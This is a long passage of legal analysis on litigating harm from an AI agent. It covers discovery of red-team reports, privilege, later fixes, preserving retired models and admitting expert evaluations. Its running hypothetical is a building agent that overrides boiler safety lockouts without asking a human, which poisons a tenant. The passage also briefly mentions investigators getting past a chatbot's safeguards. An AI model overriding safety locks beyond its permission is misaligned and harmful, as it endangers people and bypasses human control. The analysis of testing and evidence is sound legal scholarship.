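A judge can resolve that objection by ordering a sample. In U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), music publishers suing over song lyrics wanted records of users' conversations with Claude. Both sides accepted a 95 percent confidence level and expected about six records in 100,000 to be relevant, but they disagreed about the margin of error. The usual formula for the sample size is

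n = z²(1 − p) / (p × e²)

Here z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, p is the expected share of relevant records, and e is the margin of error as a fraction of p. Anthropic's proposed margin of 25 percent requires about 1 million records, and the publishers' 5 percent requires about 26 million. The judge chose roughly 11.3 percent, which gives the 5 million she ordered. With the judge's margin, measuring an override rate of 8 percent would take about 3,500 real lockouts, so the boiler developer would have trouble arguing that the burden is excessive.

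### Privilege and work product

The developer may try to withhold the report under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made for the purpose of legal advice. It may also claim that the report is work product, material that a party or its lawyers prepared because they expected litigation. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) describes two levels of protection for work product. An opponent can obtain "fact" work product by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get an equivalent. An opponent can almost never obtain "opinion" work product, which reveals a lawyer's thinking.

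Neither claim is likely to succeed. The testers ran the simulation four months before the accident to help decide which version to release, and nobody expected a lawsuit. Most courts look for the primary purpose of a communication, and copying in a lawyer doesn't change why the testers wrote the report. "You can't get privileged just by copying attorneys on emails," the security consultant Kip Boyle told a 2026 conference panel covered in TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*. If a tester had separately emailed the company's lawyer to ask whether the overrides created legal liability, that email would probably be privileged, but the report attached to it still wouldn't be.

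Privilege also doesn't protect facts. Even if the report were privileged, the plaintiff's lawyers could ask the testers under oath how often the agent had overridden a lock.

The closest precedents concern investigations of data breaches. Capital One had kept the security firm Mandiant on retainer since 2015. After a breach in 2019, the bank's outside law firm arranged for Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. But the new agreement described nearly the same work as the old one, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Compels Production of Data Breach Forensic Investigation Report*. Mandiant's report went first to the lawyers and then to many employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's auditor.

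A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. The bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if there had been no litigation, as Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* explains. A district judge upheld the order in June 2020. These rulings concerned work product and don't bind other courts, but their reasoning applies easily to AI labs. The boiler developer's position is weaker than Capital One's, because the bank could point to lawsuits it expected when it commissioned the report.

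### Red teaming led by lawyers

Some companies arrange testing to give a privilege claim a better chance of success. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, recommends two tracks. One team tests the system for ordinary business reasons, and outside lawyers direct another team that looks for legal liability. The lawyers hire a different vendor for the second team, state the legal purpose in the contract, and share the results only with people who need them. Target did something similar after a data breach, and a court held that the investigation its lawyers directed was privileged. When the paper was written, no court had ruled on such a claim for AI red teaming, but Eichen and colleagues thought it would probably succeed if the company followed these steps.

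Secrecy aside, there are reasonable arguments for having lawyers lead red teaming. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes lawyers probing a shopping assistant and medical chatbots for answers that might break consumer, privacy or health law. Engineers may not recognize such problems, and people may discuss them more frankly if they expect confidentiality. DLA Piper sells this service, which is a reason to discount its praise somewhat, but the claim that lawyers notice different failures is plausible.

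Good engineering practice tends to weaken the privilege claim. DLA Piper advises companies to test from the start of development, repeat the tests at milestones and work closely with the engineers, but a test that is part of routine development looks like ordinary business. Keeping the results within a small group helps the privilege claim, yet the engineers who have to fix the agent need to see them. Eichen and colleagues also warn that publishing even a summary can waive protection for the underlying findings, which makes privilege hard to rely on for labs that publish system cards.

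A developer can't use privileged tests selectively at trial either. If the boiler developer tells the jury that its lawyers' red team found the agent safe, the court will probably require it, in fairness, to disclose the bad results too. Lawyer-led testing makes most sense for a legal question, such as whether the agent's messages to tenants comply with housing law. Whether the agent overrides boiler locks is an engineering question that the company needs to answer anyway.

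Courts may also become suspicious of lawyers who are too involved in research. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised employees to amend internal research on harm to teenagers' mental health to reduce liability. She ordered Meta to hand over the communications under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and said it had deleted no findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge rejected the same crime-fraud argument in related litigation, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

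The dispute continued in September, when a federal judge in California ordered Meta to re-examine its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege (Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

Properly established privilege is still hard to overcome. In November 2025, a magistrate judge found that OpenAI had waived privilege over its lawyers' messages about deleted training data. The district judge set that order aside in February 2026 as "clearly erroneous or contrary to law" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says*).

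### The self-critical-analysis privilege

The developer might argue instead that the law should protect honest self-examination whether or not a lawyer was involved. A federal court in Washington accepted a version of this argument in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), when it shielded the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had reviewed patient care. The court feared that doctors would stop criticizing one another if their words could end up in a malpractice suit.

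Most courts have since rejected or sharply limited this self-critical-analysis privilege, and the US Supreme Court has never adopted it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court for the western states refused to protect routine safety reviews done before an accident, reasoning that companies have many reasons to conduct them even without the privilege, including avoiding lawsuits.

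Red teaming before release looks very much like a safety committee's routine review, so *Dowling* is an unfavorable precedent for labs. A lab could answer that its testers search for unusual failures more aggressively than a ship's committee does and need more freedom to write candidly. That is a decent policy argument, but legislatures, which have already passed laws protecting many hospital reviews, are more likely than courts to act on it.

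### Confidentiality and depositions

Trade secrets usually affect who may see a document but seldom keep it from the other side entirely. The parties negotiate a protective order that sets levels of confidentiality. In *Concord*, Anthropic marked all the Claude conversations it produced "attorneys' eyes only". The judge found this too broad and moved them to the ordinary "confidential" level, but kept the strictest label for training datasets and detailed usage counts. By the same reasoning, the boiler developer could probably restrict access to the instructions for a working attack on its agent more tightly than access to the number of overrides.

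A protective order can also limit which AI tools the lawyers use to read the documents. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) describes a Colorado order that allows only tools whose providers have agreed not to train on the material. A Kansas court banned the use of consumer AI tools on any discovery documents.

A document treated as confidential in discovery may still become public once a party files it with the court, because the company then has to justify sealing it under a separate and often stricter test. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a federal judge refused to keep confidential the ChatGPT conversations of the person who carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, and ordered their release with most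 redactions removed. Victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT engaged with the shooter's violent fantasies.

The plaintiff's lawyers will use the red-team report most effectively in depositions, where witnesses answer questions under oath before trial. They can show the report to the lead tester and ask who read it and why the company rejected its recommendation. They can also require the developer to send a representative who is prepared to testify for the company on topics the lawyers choose. In April 2026 a magistrate judge ordered a second deposition of OpenAI's representative, who had failed to answer "even the simplest questions" about efforts to limit copying by chatbots (New York Daily News' *Judge slams key OpenAI witness in copyright infringement case for 'hazy recollections'* (2026)).

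Discovery can reach senior executives. The *Concord* judge allowed a deposition of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but limited it to two and a half hours. Personal notes may be discoverable too. A judge made OpenAI's president hand over parts of a journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If the boiler developer's launch manager kept private notes about why the approval step had to be removed, the plaintiff has a good chance of reading those notes.

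### Tests run for the lawsuit

The plaintiff's lawyers will probably test the agent themselves. Suppose they simulate 400 lockouts, the agent overrides six of them, and the complaint describes only those six. The developer will want to see the other 394, because they show that the agent failed in 1.5% of the tests rather than in all of them.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors claimed that OpenAI had trained its models on their books, and supported the claim with summaries written by ChatGPT. OpenAI asked for every prompt the plaintiffs had tried, including those that produced nothing useful. A magistrate judge agreed. He treated the failed prompts as fact work product and held that the plaintiffs had waived protection by using the successful ones. Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) explains that he also thought OpenAI couldn't recreate the tests without the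 prompts and account settings. The district judge reversed him in August 2024. She held that the prompts were opinion work product because lawyers had written them and they showed how the lawyers planned to prove the case. The plaintiffs still had to disclose the prompts and settings behind the examples in their complaint.

The *Concord* judge followed *Tremblay* in May 2025, when the publishers had produced 4,659 prompts and outputs and Anthropic wanted the rest. By December, the publishers planned to have investigators testify that they had got past Claude's safeguards with prompts "anyone could do". The judge decided that Anthropic couldn't properly cross-examine those witnesses without seeing their failed attempts. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), she ordered the publishers to hand over everything that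 investigators and client witnesses had tried after the suit began.

The prompts that the publishers had to disclose included those that lawyers had drafted and given to the investigators, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) notes. Prompts that only the lawyers had used stayed protected. For the investigation before the suit, the publishers had to disclose only statistics on successes and failures. The judge applied the principle that a party "supplying the numerator" must let its opponent discover the denominator.

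The injured woman's lawyers can therefore describe six failures in the complaint and may keep the other attempts private for a while. If an investigator later testifies that ordinary repair requests make the agent override locks, the lawyers should expect to disclose all 400 attempts. The developer should likewise expect to disclose its other runs if its witness testifies to a thousand clean ones.

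Lawyers might try to avoid this by asking a consultant who won't testify to search for failures, then giving only the successful prompts to an expert who will. Federal rules generally protect such consultants from discovery, but a judge who follows *Concord* could still order the party to disclose how many attempts the consultant made. Without that number, a juror can't do any of Kaur's calculations of how much weight a test result deserves.

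A testifying expert's prompts may be discoverable as part of the expert's method. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* (2026), a Connecticut federal court held on this ground that an expert had to disclose the AI prompts used to narrow a set of documents. Prompts used to test an agent are surely part of the expert's method too.

### Evidence of later fixes

A month after the poisoning, the boiler developer releases an update that makes its agent ask a human before overriding any lock. The plaintiff wants to tell the jury that the fix took only a month. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents this. If a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, a party may not use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule is mainly meant to avoid discouraging people from making things safer after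 an accident.

The rule allows the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this. A developer that claims an ask-first agent was technically impossible therefore risks making the update admissible. If it accepts that such an agent was possible and argues only that the delays weren't worth it, many judges will still exclude the update. Maryland's highest court excluded similar evidence in *Tuer v. McDonald* (1997), where a hospital had changed its practice on a blood-thinning drug after a patient's death. Its doctors had testified that the old practice seemed safer at the time, not that the new one had been impossible. A plaintiff can also use a later fix to contradict a witness, for instance one who insists that the old agent was as safe as anyone could make it. Judges usually read this exception narrowly, since nearly any defense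 of the old design would otherwise make the fix admissible.

Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury. Suppose the developer sold the agent in September and released an ask-first version in December, but the property company was still using the old one when the tenant was poisoned in January. The rule doesn't exclude the December version, because it was released before the poisoning. The plaintiff could use it to ask why the developer hadn't updated existing customers. A developer that ships a new model every few weeks will often have one or two such releases between the sale and the accident.

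Model releases after the accident are harder to classify. A new model might override fewer locks even though the developer built it mainly to write better code. The rule's wording doesn't depend on the developer's motive, so the model could count as a protected measure. But the policy behind the rule gives little reason to protect it, because the developer would have released the model anyway to keep up with competitors.

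California's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a case about a gearbox that the manufacturer later made from a stronger metal. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one plaintiff from using the fix as evidence. California's rule therefore excludes later fixes as proof of negligence but not in strict-liability claims. Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 even to state-law claims. The injured woman may therefore be able to use the update as evidence in a California state court but not if the developer moves the case to federal court.

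Rule 407 also doesn't usually protect a defendant from evidence of someone else's fix. In *Pau v. Yosemite Park and Curry Co.* (1991), a woman died riding a rented bicycle, and the National Park Service later put up a sign banning bicycles from the path. The appeals court held that the rule didn't exclude evidence of the sign in a suit against the rental company. If the property company removes the agent's permission to override lockouts, the plaintiff could offer that change as evidence against the developer. The developer might also want it admitted, to show that the property company had controlled the danger all along.

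Suppose the developer reruns the simulation with blocked flues after the accident, and the agent overrides 11 of 50 lockouts. A court might have to decide whether this evaluation is itself a "measure." Federal appeals courts have mostly held that investigating an accident is different from fixing its cause. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), for example, the court refused to treat a manufacturer's analysis of a fire as a remedial measure. One older decision, *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), did exclude a police department's internal investigation and disciplinary proceedings.

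Under the majority view, the jury could hear about the 11 overrides but not the update they led to. If the developer made the blocked-flue test a permanent condition of release, that policy would look much more like a remedial measure, since it prevents unsafe versions from reaching customers. A judge might admit the results and redact the recommendations. The developer could still claim work product if its lawyers had ordered the evaluation because of the expected lawsuit. It would then face the same questions as Capital One did.

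Rule 407 doesn't stop the plaintiff from obtaining the update in discovery, because it governs only what the jury hears. Her expert can use the new version to learn what was wrong with the old one.

### When the model has been retired

By the time an expert is ready to test the boiler agent, the developer may have replaced its model several times. Keeping the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) isn't enough to recreate the agent.

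| What to preserve | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Model weights and the software that runs them | Without them, nobody can rerun the old model |
| Standing instructions, tool descriptions and sampling settings | Small changes to these can alter how often the agent overrides a lock |
| Classifiers and other safeguards | The model alone may be more or less dangerous than the agent customers used |
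| The deployer's permissions and building-software version | These determined whether the agent could carry out an override |
| Logs of the accident and comparable jobs | Models can respond differently each time, so a rerun can't show what happened that night |

The property company can preserve its logs and permissions, but it probably never had the model's weights. The injured woman's lawyers should therefore write to both companies soon after the accident, asking them to preserve evidence. A lab that already keeps weights voluntarily will find it hard to call doing so an unreasonable burden. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

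An expert can test the weights without taking them away. In the New York copyright litigation, *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) set terms for inspecting data that Microsoft had used to post-train OpenAI's models. The parties in the boiler case could agree on similar terms for running the old agent on the developer's computers.

If the developer has deleted the model, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) limits how the judge can respond. The rule applies when electronic information was lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the plaintiff's case, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair that harm, such as letting her lawyers tell the jury about the deletion. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the missing evidence was unfavorable, or enter judgment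 against the developer, only after finding that the developer intended to deprive the plaintiff of the evidence. In a 2025 opinion about missing locomotive video, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana emphasized that judges can't use their inherent powers to avoid this requirement.

A company can lose evidence without having been careless. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* describes a case in which the court found the manufacturer's imperfect efforts to preserve evidence good enough. It contrasts this with a healthcare company that preserved one person's records and deleted the rest. That company's chief information officer testified that one purpose of its retention policy was to destroy "bad emails".

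Severe sanctions are unlikely if the boiler developer removed the old model in March under a routine schedule because an engineer had missed the litigation hold. They are more likely if someone deleted the transcripts the week after the complaint arrived. In a July 2026 request for sanctions, news organizations accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its data for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

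Logs from before a fix can be especially valuable because they show how the system behaved without it. The judge who ordered disclosure of the OpenAI president's journal also ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. For the boiler agent, an expert could compare jobs before and after the ask-first update to estimate how many overrides the update prevented and how many repairs it delayed. Even if Rule 407 excludes evidence of the update, the older logs show how often the original agent overrode real lockouts.

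## Getting evaluation experts past the judge

Once the injured woman's lawyers have the old agent and its logs, they need experts to explain them to the jury. Suppose they hire a benchmark expert, who will testify that the boiler agent fails a recognized safety benchmark for agents that control equipment, and a prevention expert, who will testify that the ask-first version would have prevented the poisoning. The developer will ask the judge to keep both from testifying. In states where the plaintiff has to prove an alternative design, losing the prevention expert could end her design-defect claim before trial.

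### Rule 702 and its state variants

In federal court, the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) governs expert testimony. Experience can qualify an expert as well as education can, so a skilled red-teamer doesn't need a degree. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
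- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" wording and the current form of the last condition date from December 2023. The rulemakers explained that many courts had wrongly left jurors to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. The judge has to decide both questions first. A federal appeals court had already enforced this in *Sardis v. Overhead Door* (2021). It reversed a wrongful-death verdict for the plaintiff because the trial court had "improperly abdicated its critical gatekeeping role", according to ALFA International's *The Standards for Admission of Expert Testimony Under Federal Rule of Evidence*.

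An expert's opinion only has to be reliable, which is a lower standard than being correct, and a judge can't exclude an expert merely for choosing one accepted test over another. Two experts who rely on the conflicting studies of Progent could therefore both testify, and the judge wouldn't decide which one is right. According to the rule's official notes, exclusion is the exception.

To judge reliability, courts start with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The Supreme Court listed five factors, none of them decisive: whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its general acceptance among scientists.

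The Court extended the judge's duty to engineers and other technical experts in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). A minivan's tire had blown out, killing a passenger, and the plaintiffs' expert blamed a defect after examining the tire by sight and touch. He considered a tire that failed this way defective unless it showed at least two of four signs of misuse. This tire showed some of them, which he explained away, and he couldn't say whether it had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony, noting that nothing in the record showed other experts using his two-sign test. A red-teamer who judged an agent unsafe based only on her own impression would have the same problem.

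Some state courts, including those in New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, still follow *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a novel scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. This requirement favors an expert who uses a popular benchmark over one who uses a newer and better test.

California has a similar test for new scientific techniques, and *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012) requires judges to exclude speculative testimony from any expert. In that case, a small dental-implant company sued over a failed clinical trial. Its best annual profit was about $100,000, but its expert compared it with the industry's leaders and estimated lost profits of $200 million to more than $1 billion. The state's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. An expert who used four simulated overrides to forecast hundreds of poisonings would be speculating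 in much the same way.

### The five factors applied to two experts

The table shows what would help or hurt each of the injured woman's experts.

| Factor | "This agent fails a recognized benchmark" | "Asking first would have prevented the harm" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Helps: the developer can rerun the same tasks. Hurts: the tasks are secret, or "fails" has no fixed meaning | Helps: he replayed the January job with and without the approval step. Hurts: he only reasons that someone would have noticed |
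| Error rate | Helps: she checked the scoring against human readers. Hurts: she has one score from one run | Helps: he counted the overrides that still got through. Hurts: he assumes there would be none |
| Peer review | Helps: she ran a published benchmark unchanged. Hurts: she rewrote the tasks and nobody else has examined them | Helps: published tests cover approval steps on similar agents. Hurts: the paper he cites concerns a different danger |
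| Standards and controls | Helps: she followed a written procedure. Hurts: she moved the pass mark after seeing the results | Helps: only the approval step differed between the two versions. Hurts: he changed the model as well |
| General acceptance | Helps: researchers use the benchmark for this kind of risk. Hurts: they use it for another, such as hidden instructions in web pages | Helps: rival agents ask before operating equipment. Hurts: they ask only before running software commands |

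Expert testimony can be admitted despite weakness on one factor. Courts have admitted opinions that lacked peer review when widely accepted science supported them, which matters in a field where research moves faster than journal publication. But the Court remarked in *Kumho* that general acceptance doesn't help when the discipline itself is unreliable, as with astrology. A developer might make this argument against attack success rates, citing the criticisms by Chouldechova and colleagues.

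The prevention expert has the harder job because he must show both that the agent would have asked for approval and that the person it asked would have refused. The developer's own trial supports only the first point. Building managers may approve requests out of habit, so he also needs evidence of how they respond. Without that evidence, the judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between his data and his opinion, as the Supreme Court put it in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997).

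A benchmark expert can defend a narrow claim, such as "the agent overrode the lock in 8 percent of these tasks", more easily than a broad one, such as "the agent is unsafe". She may also teach the jury general principles, such as how an agent decides which tool to use, without applying them to the accident. Her testimony must still be reliable and relevant to the facts of the case.

### Experts who name a standard

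Judges in older product cases have criticized experts who mention a standard but don't use it. Among the rulings Hurwitz and Lu collected, *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* (2018) excluded an opinion about inadequate warnings because the expert cited a safety standard without applying it or offering any supporting literature. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), the expert listed the applicable standards in his report but never engaged with them. That judge listed nine signs of reliability for technical experts, including test data, industry practice, accident history and the feasibility of the proposed change. An AI expert would repeat the mistake by listing the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and then declaring the boiler agent defective without applying either.

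Citing a standard to support an opinion already formed doesn't help an expert much either. In *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005), the court excluded the testimony of an expert who had used engineering standards this way. In *Norris v. Excel* (2015), the judge doubted that the standards body had ever adopted the "design safety hierarchy" that the expert attributed to it. A judge would likely have the same doubt about an expert who called a checklist from a company's blog an industry benchmark.

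A judge can exclude part of an expert's testimony if the expert relies on the wrong standard. The judge in *Almonte v. Averna* (2015) rejected an expert's use of workplace-safety rules but accepted his analysis under a mechanical engineering standard.

Courts often treat an expert who ignores standards more leniently than one who misuses them. Several have held that failing to cite a standard affects only how much weight the testimony deserves, not whether it is admissible. But in *Holmes v. Wing Enterprises* (2009), a ladder case, the judge criticized an expert for not consulting an existing test for the problem in dispute, a slipping foot. That omission may have mattered more because the test could have proved the expert wrong, while citing another document would have proved little. If a good benchmark exists for agents that control equipment, an expert who designs her own test should also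 run the existing one or explain why it doesn't fit.

Courts can also reject an expert's opinion when it rests on the expert's own pass mark. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), a California appeals court ruled for the defendant because the plaintiff's expert offered only a personal opinion that the standard should have been higher. An expert who says that an agent scoring 98 percent should have scored 99.9 percent needs a reason that other engineers would recognize.

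### An alternative that nobody has tested

The Restatement doesn't require a plaintiff to build a prototype of her safer design, but her expert still has to satisfy Rule 702. In *Watkins v. Telsmith* (1997), a conveyor fell and killed a worker. The plaintiff's engineer proposed safer designs without drawings, calculations or tests, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. The court called it "exactly backwards" to let experts escape scrutiny by relying on general engineering principles.

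*Nease v. Ford* (2017) went further and overturned a verdict of about $3 million. The plaintiff's expert believed that debris had jammed a pickup truck's speed-control cable, but he had never shown that this could happen in a real truck. He also hadn't tested his proposed alternatives.

Courts don't always require testing. They may accept calculations, published results or a similar product already in use if the expert connects them to the accident. A standard published after the product was made can also help. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a court let the plaintiff's experts use one because they offered it to show that a more stable lift design was feasible, not to show what the industry had known earlier.

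Judges may expect more testing from AI experts than from mechanical engineers, because rebuilding a forklift is expensive, while adding an approval step to an agent and rerunning a job might take an afternoon. That expectation would be unfair to an expert who can't access the model because the developer has retired it. In the boiler case, the prevention expert has an advantage over most experts because the developer has already tested his alternative.

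### What is different about agents

Because an agent's behavior varies from run to run, two careful experts who each run 50 jobs could report override rates of 2 and 16 percent for the same agent. A judge who sees both figures might conclude that the method is unreliable. The experts should explain that the rate is reproducible over enough jobs even though a single run isn't, and they should state in advance how much they expect the measured rate to vary.

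The agent in the test may also differ from the one used in the building, and Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on more than the model. The expert should therefore list every known difference in version, instructions, tools and permissions, and rerun some jobs while varying the important ones. If the override rate barely changes, the analytical gap is small.

Judges distrust research done for a lawsuit. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges asked whether the experts' opinions had grown out of independent research or had been developed "expressly for purposes of testifying". Nearly every test the plaintiff's side runs on the boiler agent will be done for testimony. The plaintiff's expert might try prompts until the agent misbehaves and then present those prompts as typical.

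This matters most when an expert wants to say how often overrides happen, not just that they can. She must then choose the jobs before seeing the results, ideally at random from the property company's repair records.

When software scores an evaluation, its results resemble expert testimony, but nobody can cross-examine the software. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, confirms that Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on AI. His committee, which advises federal rulemakers, has also drafted guidance on AI evidence offered without an expert. The draft suggests that a judge consider whether others have validated the system in similar circumstances and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its results, the judge should usually exclude them, although validation studies showing a low error rate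 can justify admitting them.

For overrides, the expert can avoid the problem, because the simulated building software records whether the agent overrode the lock. A model grader is more useful for vaguer questions, such as whether the agent's messages misled tenants about a danger. Checking a sample by hand then gives two figures: d, the share of misleading messages that the grader catches, and f, the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The corrected rate is

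true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f)

If the grader flags 9 percent of messages, catches 90 percent of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others, about 6.9 percent of messages are misleading. An expert who reports only the 9 percent figure invites an objection about error rates.

Finding an independent expert may be difficult because the people who know frontier agents best often work at the labs, used to work there, or depend on them for access. Judges normally leave a witness's bias to cross-examination, so a former employee who owns shares in the developer can still testify. Lack of access is more serious because it can leave an outside expert without enough data. Furman's committee would have judges consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, for example through research licenses. A developer that refuses access and then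 attacks the plaintiff's expert for testing the wrong version will probably get little sympathy from the judge.

### Reports by people who don't testify

Much of the evidence about an agent is in reports whose writers won't be in court. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Judges generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it.

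Federal Rule 801 exempts an opposing party's own statements from the hearsay rule. The injured woman can therefore use the system card against the developer, along with most of its employees' messages about their work. The developer can't use this exemption to offer the card as proof that the agent is safe. It could call the people who ran the tests, or rely on the exception for business records, which covers records that a company routinely makes at the time of the events they describe. Simulation logs fit that exception well, but a system card written partly to reassure customers does not. If the property company is also a defendant, it can object to the jury using the developer's card against it.

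Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. If the transcript includes the agent's own reasoning that the lockout was probably a false alarm, the rule is unlikely to keep it out. An expert would have to address whether that reasoning explains why the agent acted.

A third party's report is harder to get admitted. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report would be hearsay if a plaintiff offered it to prove that the company's monitoring was weak, but not if she offered it only to prove that Anthropic had received a warning. If a developer repeats an outside reviewer's findings as its own view, it may have adopted them, which would bring them within the hearsay exemption for a party's statements. A hearsay exception covers factual findings from a public body's legally authorized investigation, but it's uncertain whether voluntary testing by a foreign agency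 such as AISI would qualify.

Rule 703 lets the expert avoid much of this problem. She may base her opinion on inadmissible reports if experts in her field would reasonably rely on them, as doctors rely on notes from nurses. But the side calling her may disclose those reports to the jury only if their value in helping jurors assess her opinion substantially outweighs their prejudicial effect. The benchmark expert might therefore be allowed to tell the jury that she considered outside evaluations, but not what they found.

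### Evidence that could mislead the jury

Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. Red-team records often create this danger. A transcript in which the boiler agent explains how to make nerve gas would horrify jurors, but they would learn almost nothing about boilers from it. They might also mistake a grader's label such as "critical safety failure" for a legal finding. The developer's "98 percent safe" slide would also be misleading if the other 2 percent includes every lockout in the test.

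Judges can often fix such problems without excluding the evidence. They can remove the label, require the side showing a transcript to say how many attempts were made, or instruct jurors that passing a benchmark doesn't settle the case. Hurwitz and Lu compare AI standards with X-rays, which doctors in the 1890s feared would mislead juries. Courts began admitting X-rays in 1897 but required experts to explain them. The comparison is encouraging, but a benchmark shows what an agent did outside the disputed incident, so it is less direct evidence than an X-ray of the plaintiff's own bone.

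### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 may not apply if a party offers AI output without an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. No evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony. In the boiler case, a building manager might testify that a monitoring program had rated the agent "unsafe".

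Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's four conditions to such evidence. The rulemakers published a version for comment in August 2025, and most commentators thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. Williams (2026) reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the US Justice Department believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. In May 2026 Furman's committee produced a new draft limited to AI. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, and the party offering the evidence would have to give notice. The committee then decided to consult technical specialists before seeking more public comment.

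Proposed FRE 707 was still not in force in late 2026 and may never be. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled an October symposium to consider whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

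Rule 707 would probably change little in suits over agents, because the parties will nearly always need experts anyway. The rule also wouldn't naturally cover a log showing that an agent overrode a lock, because the log is a record of what the agent did, not an expert-like opinion. A grader's verdict on that log is much closer to an expert opinion.

### A protocol for the expert

The injured woman's experts could combine their work in one study. It would be expensive, but a claim for lasting brain damage can justify the expense. The study probably wouldn't be worth paying for in a claim for $20,000 of dead plants.

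1. **Write the plan first.** The experts record the question, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the result that would prove them wrong. This makes the theory testable and answers the suspicion that they shaped the study for the lawsuit.
2. **Match the agent.** They run the version the property company used, with the same instructions, tools and permissions, and list every difference they can't remove. This narrows the analytical gap.
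3. **Choose realistic jobs.** They draw 200 lockouts at random from repair records, including some with blocked flues, and simulate them. They also run any recognized benchmark that fits, which helps with general acceptance and avoids the criticism in *Holmes*.
4. **Change one thing.** They run each job five times on the original agent and five times on the ask-first version. Working building managers answer the approval requests, mixed in with routine ones. This supplies the control and tests both parts of the prevention opinion.
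5. **Measure the errors.** They take overrides from the software's log and check any model grader against people who don't know which version they are reading. They also report uncertainty. At an override rate of 8 percent, 1,000 runs would give a margin of about 2.5 percentage points if repeat runs of the same job had a correlation of 0.3.
6. **Look for other causes.** They check whether an engineer or the building software could have overridden the January lockout. Courts have excluded experts who ignored obvious alternatives.
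7. **Let someone else repeat it.** An outside researcher reruns a sample, and the developer receives the code, the settings and every result. This partly makes up for the lack of peer review.
8. **Report no more than the results support.** If an expert departs from the plan, the report says so and explains why.

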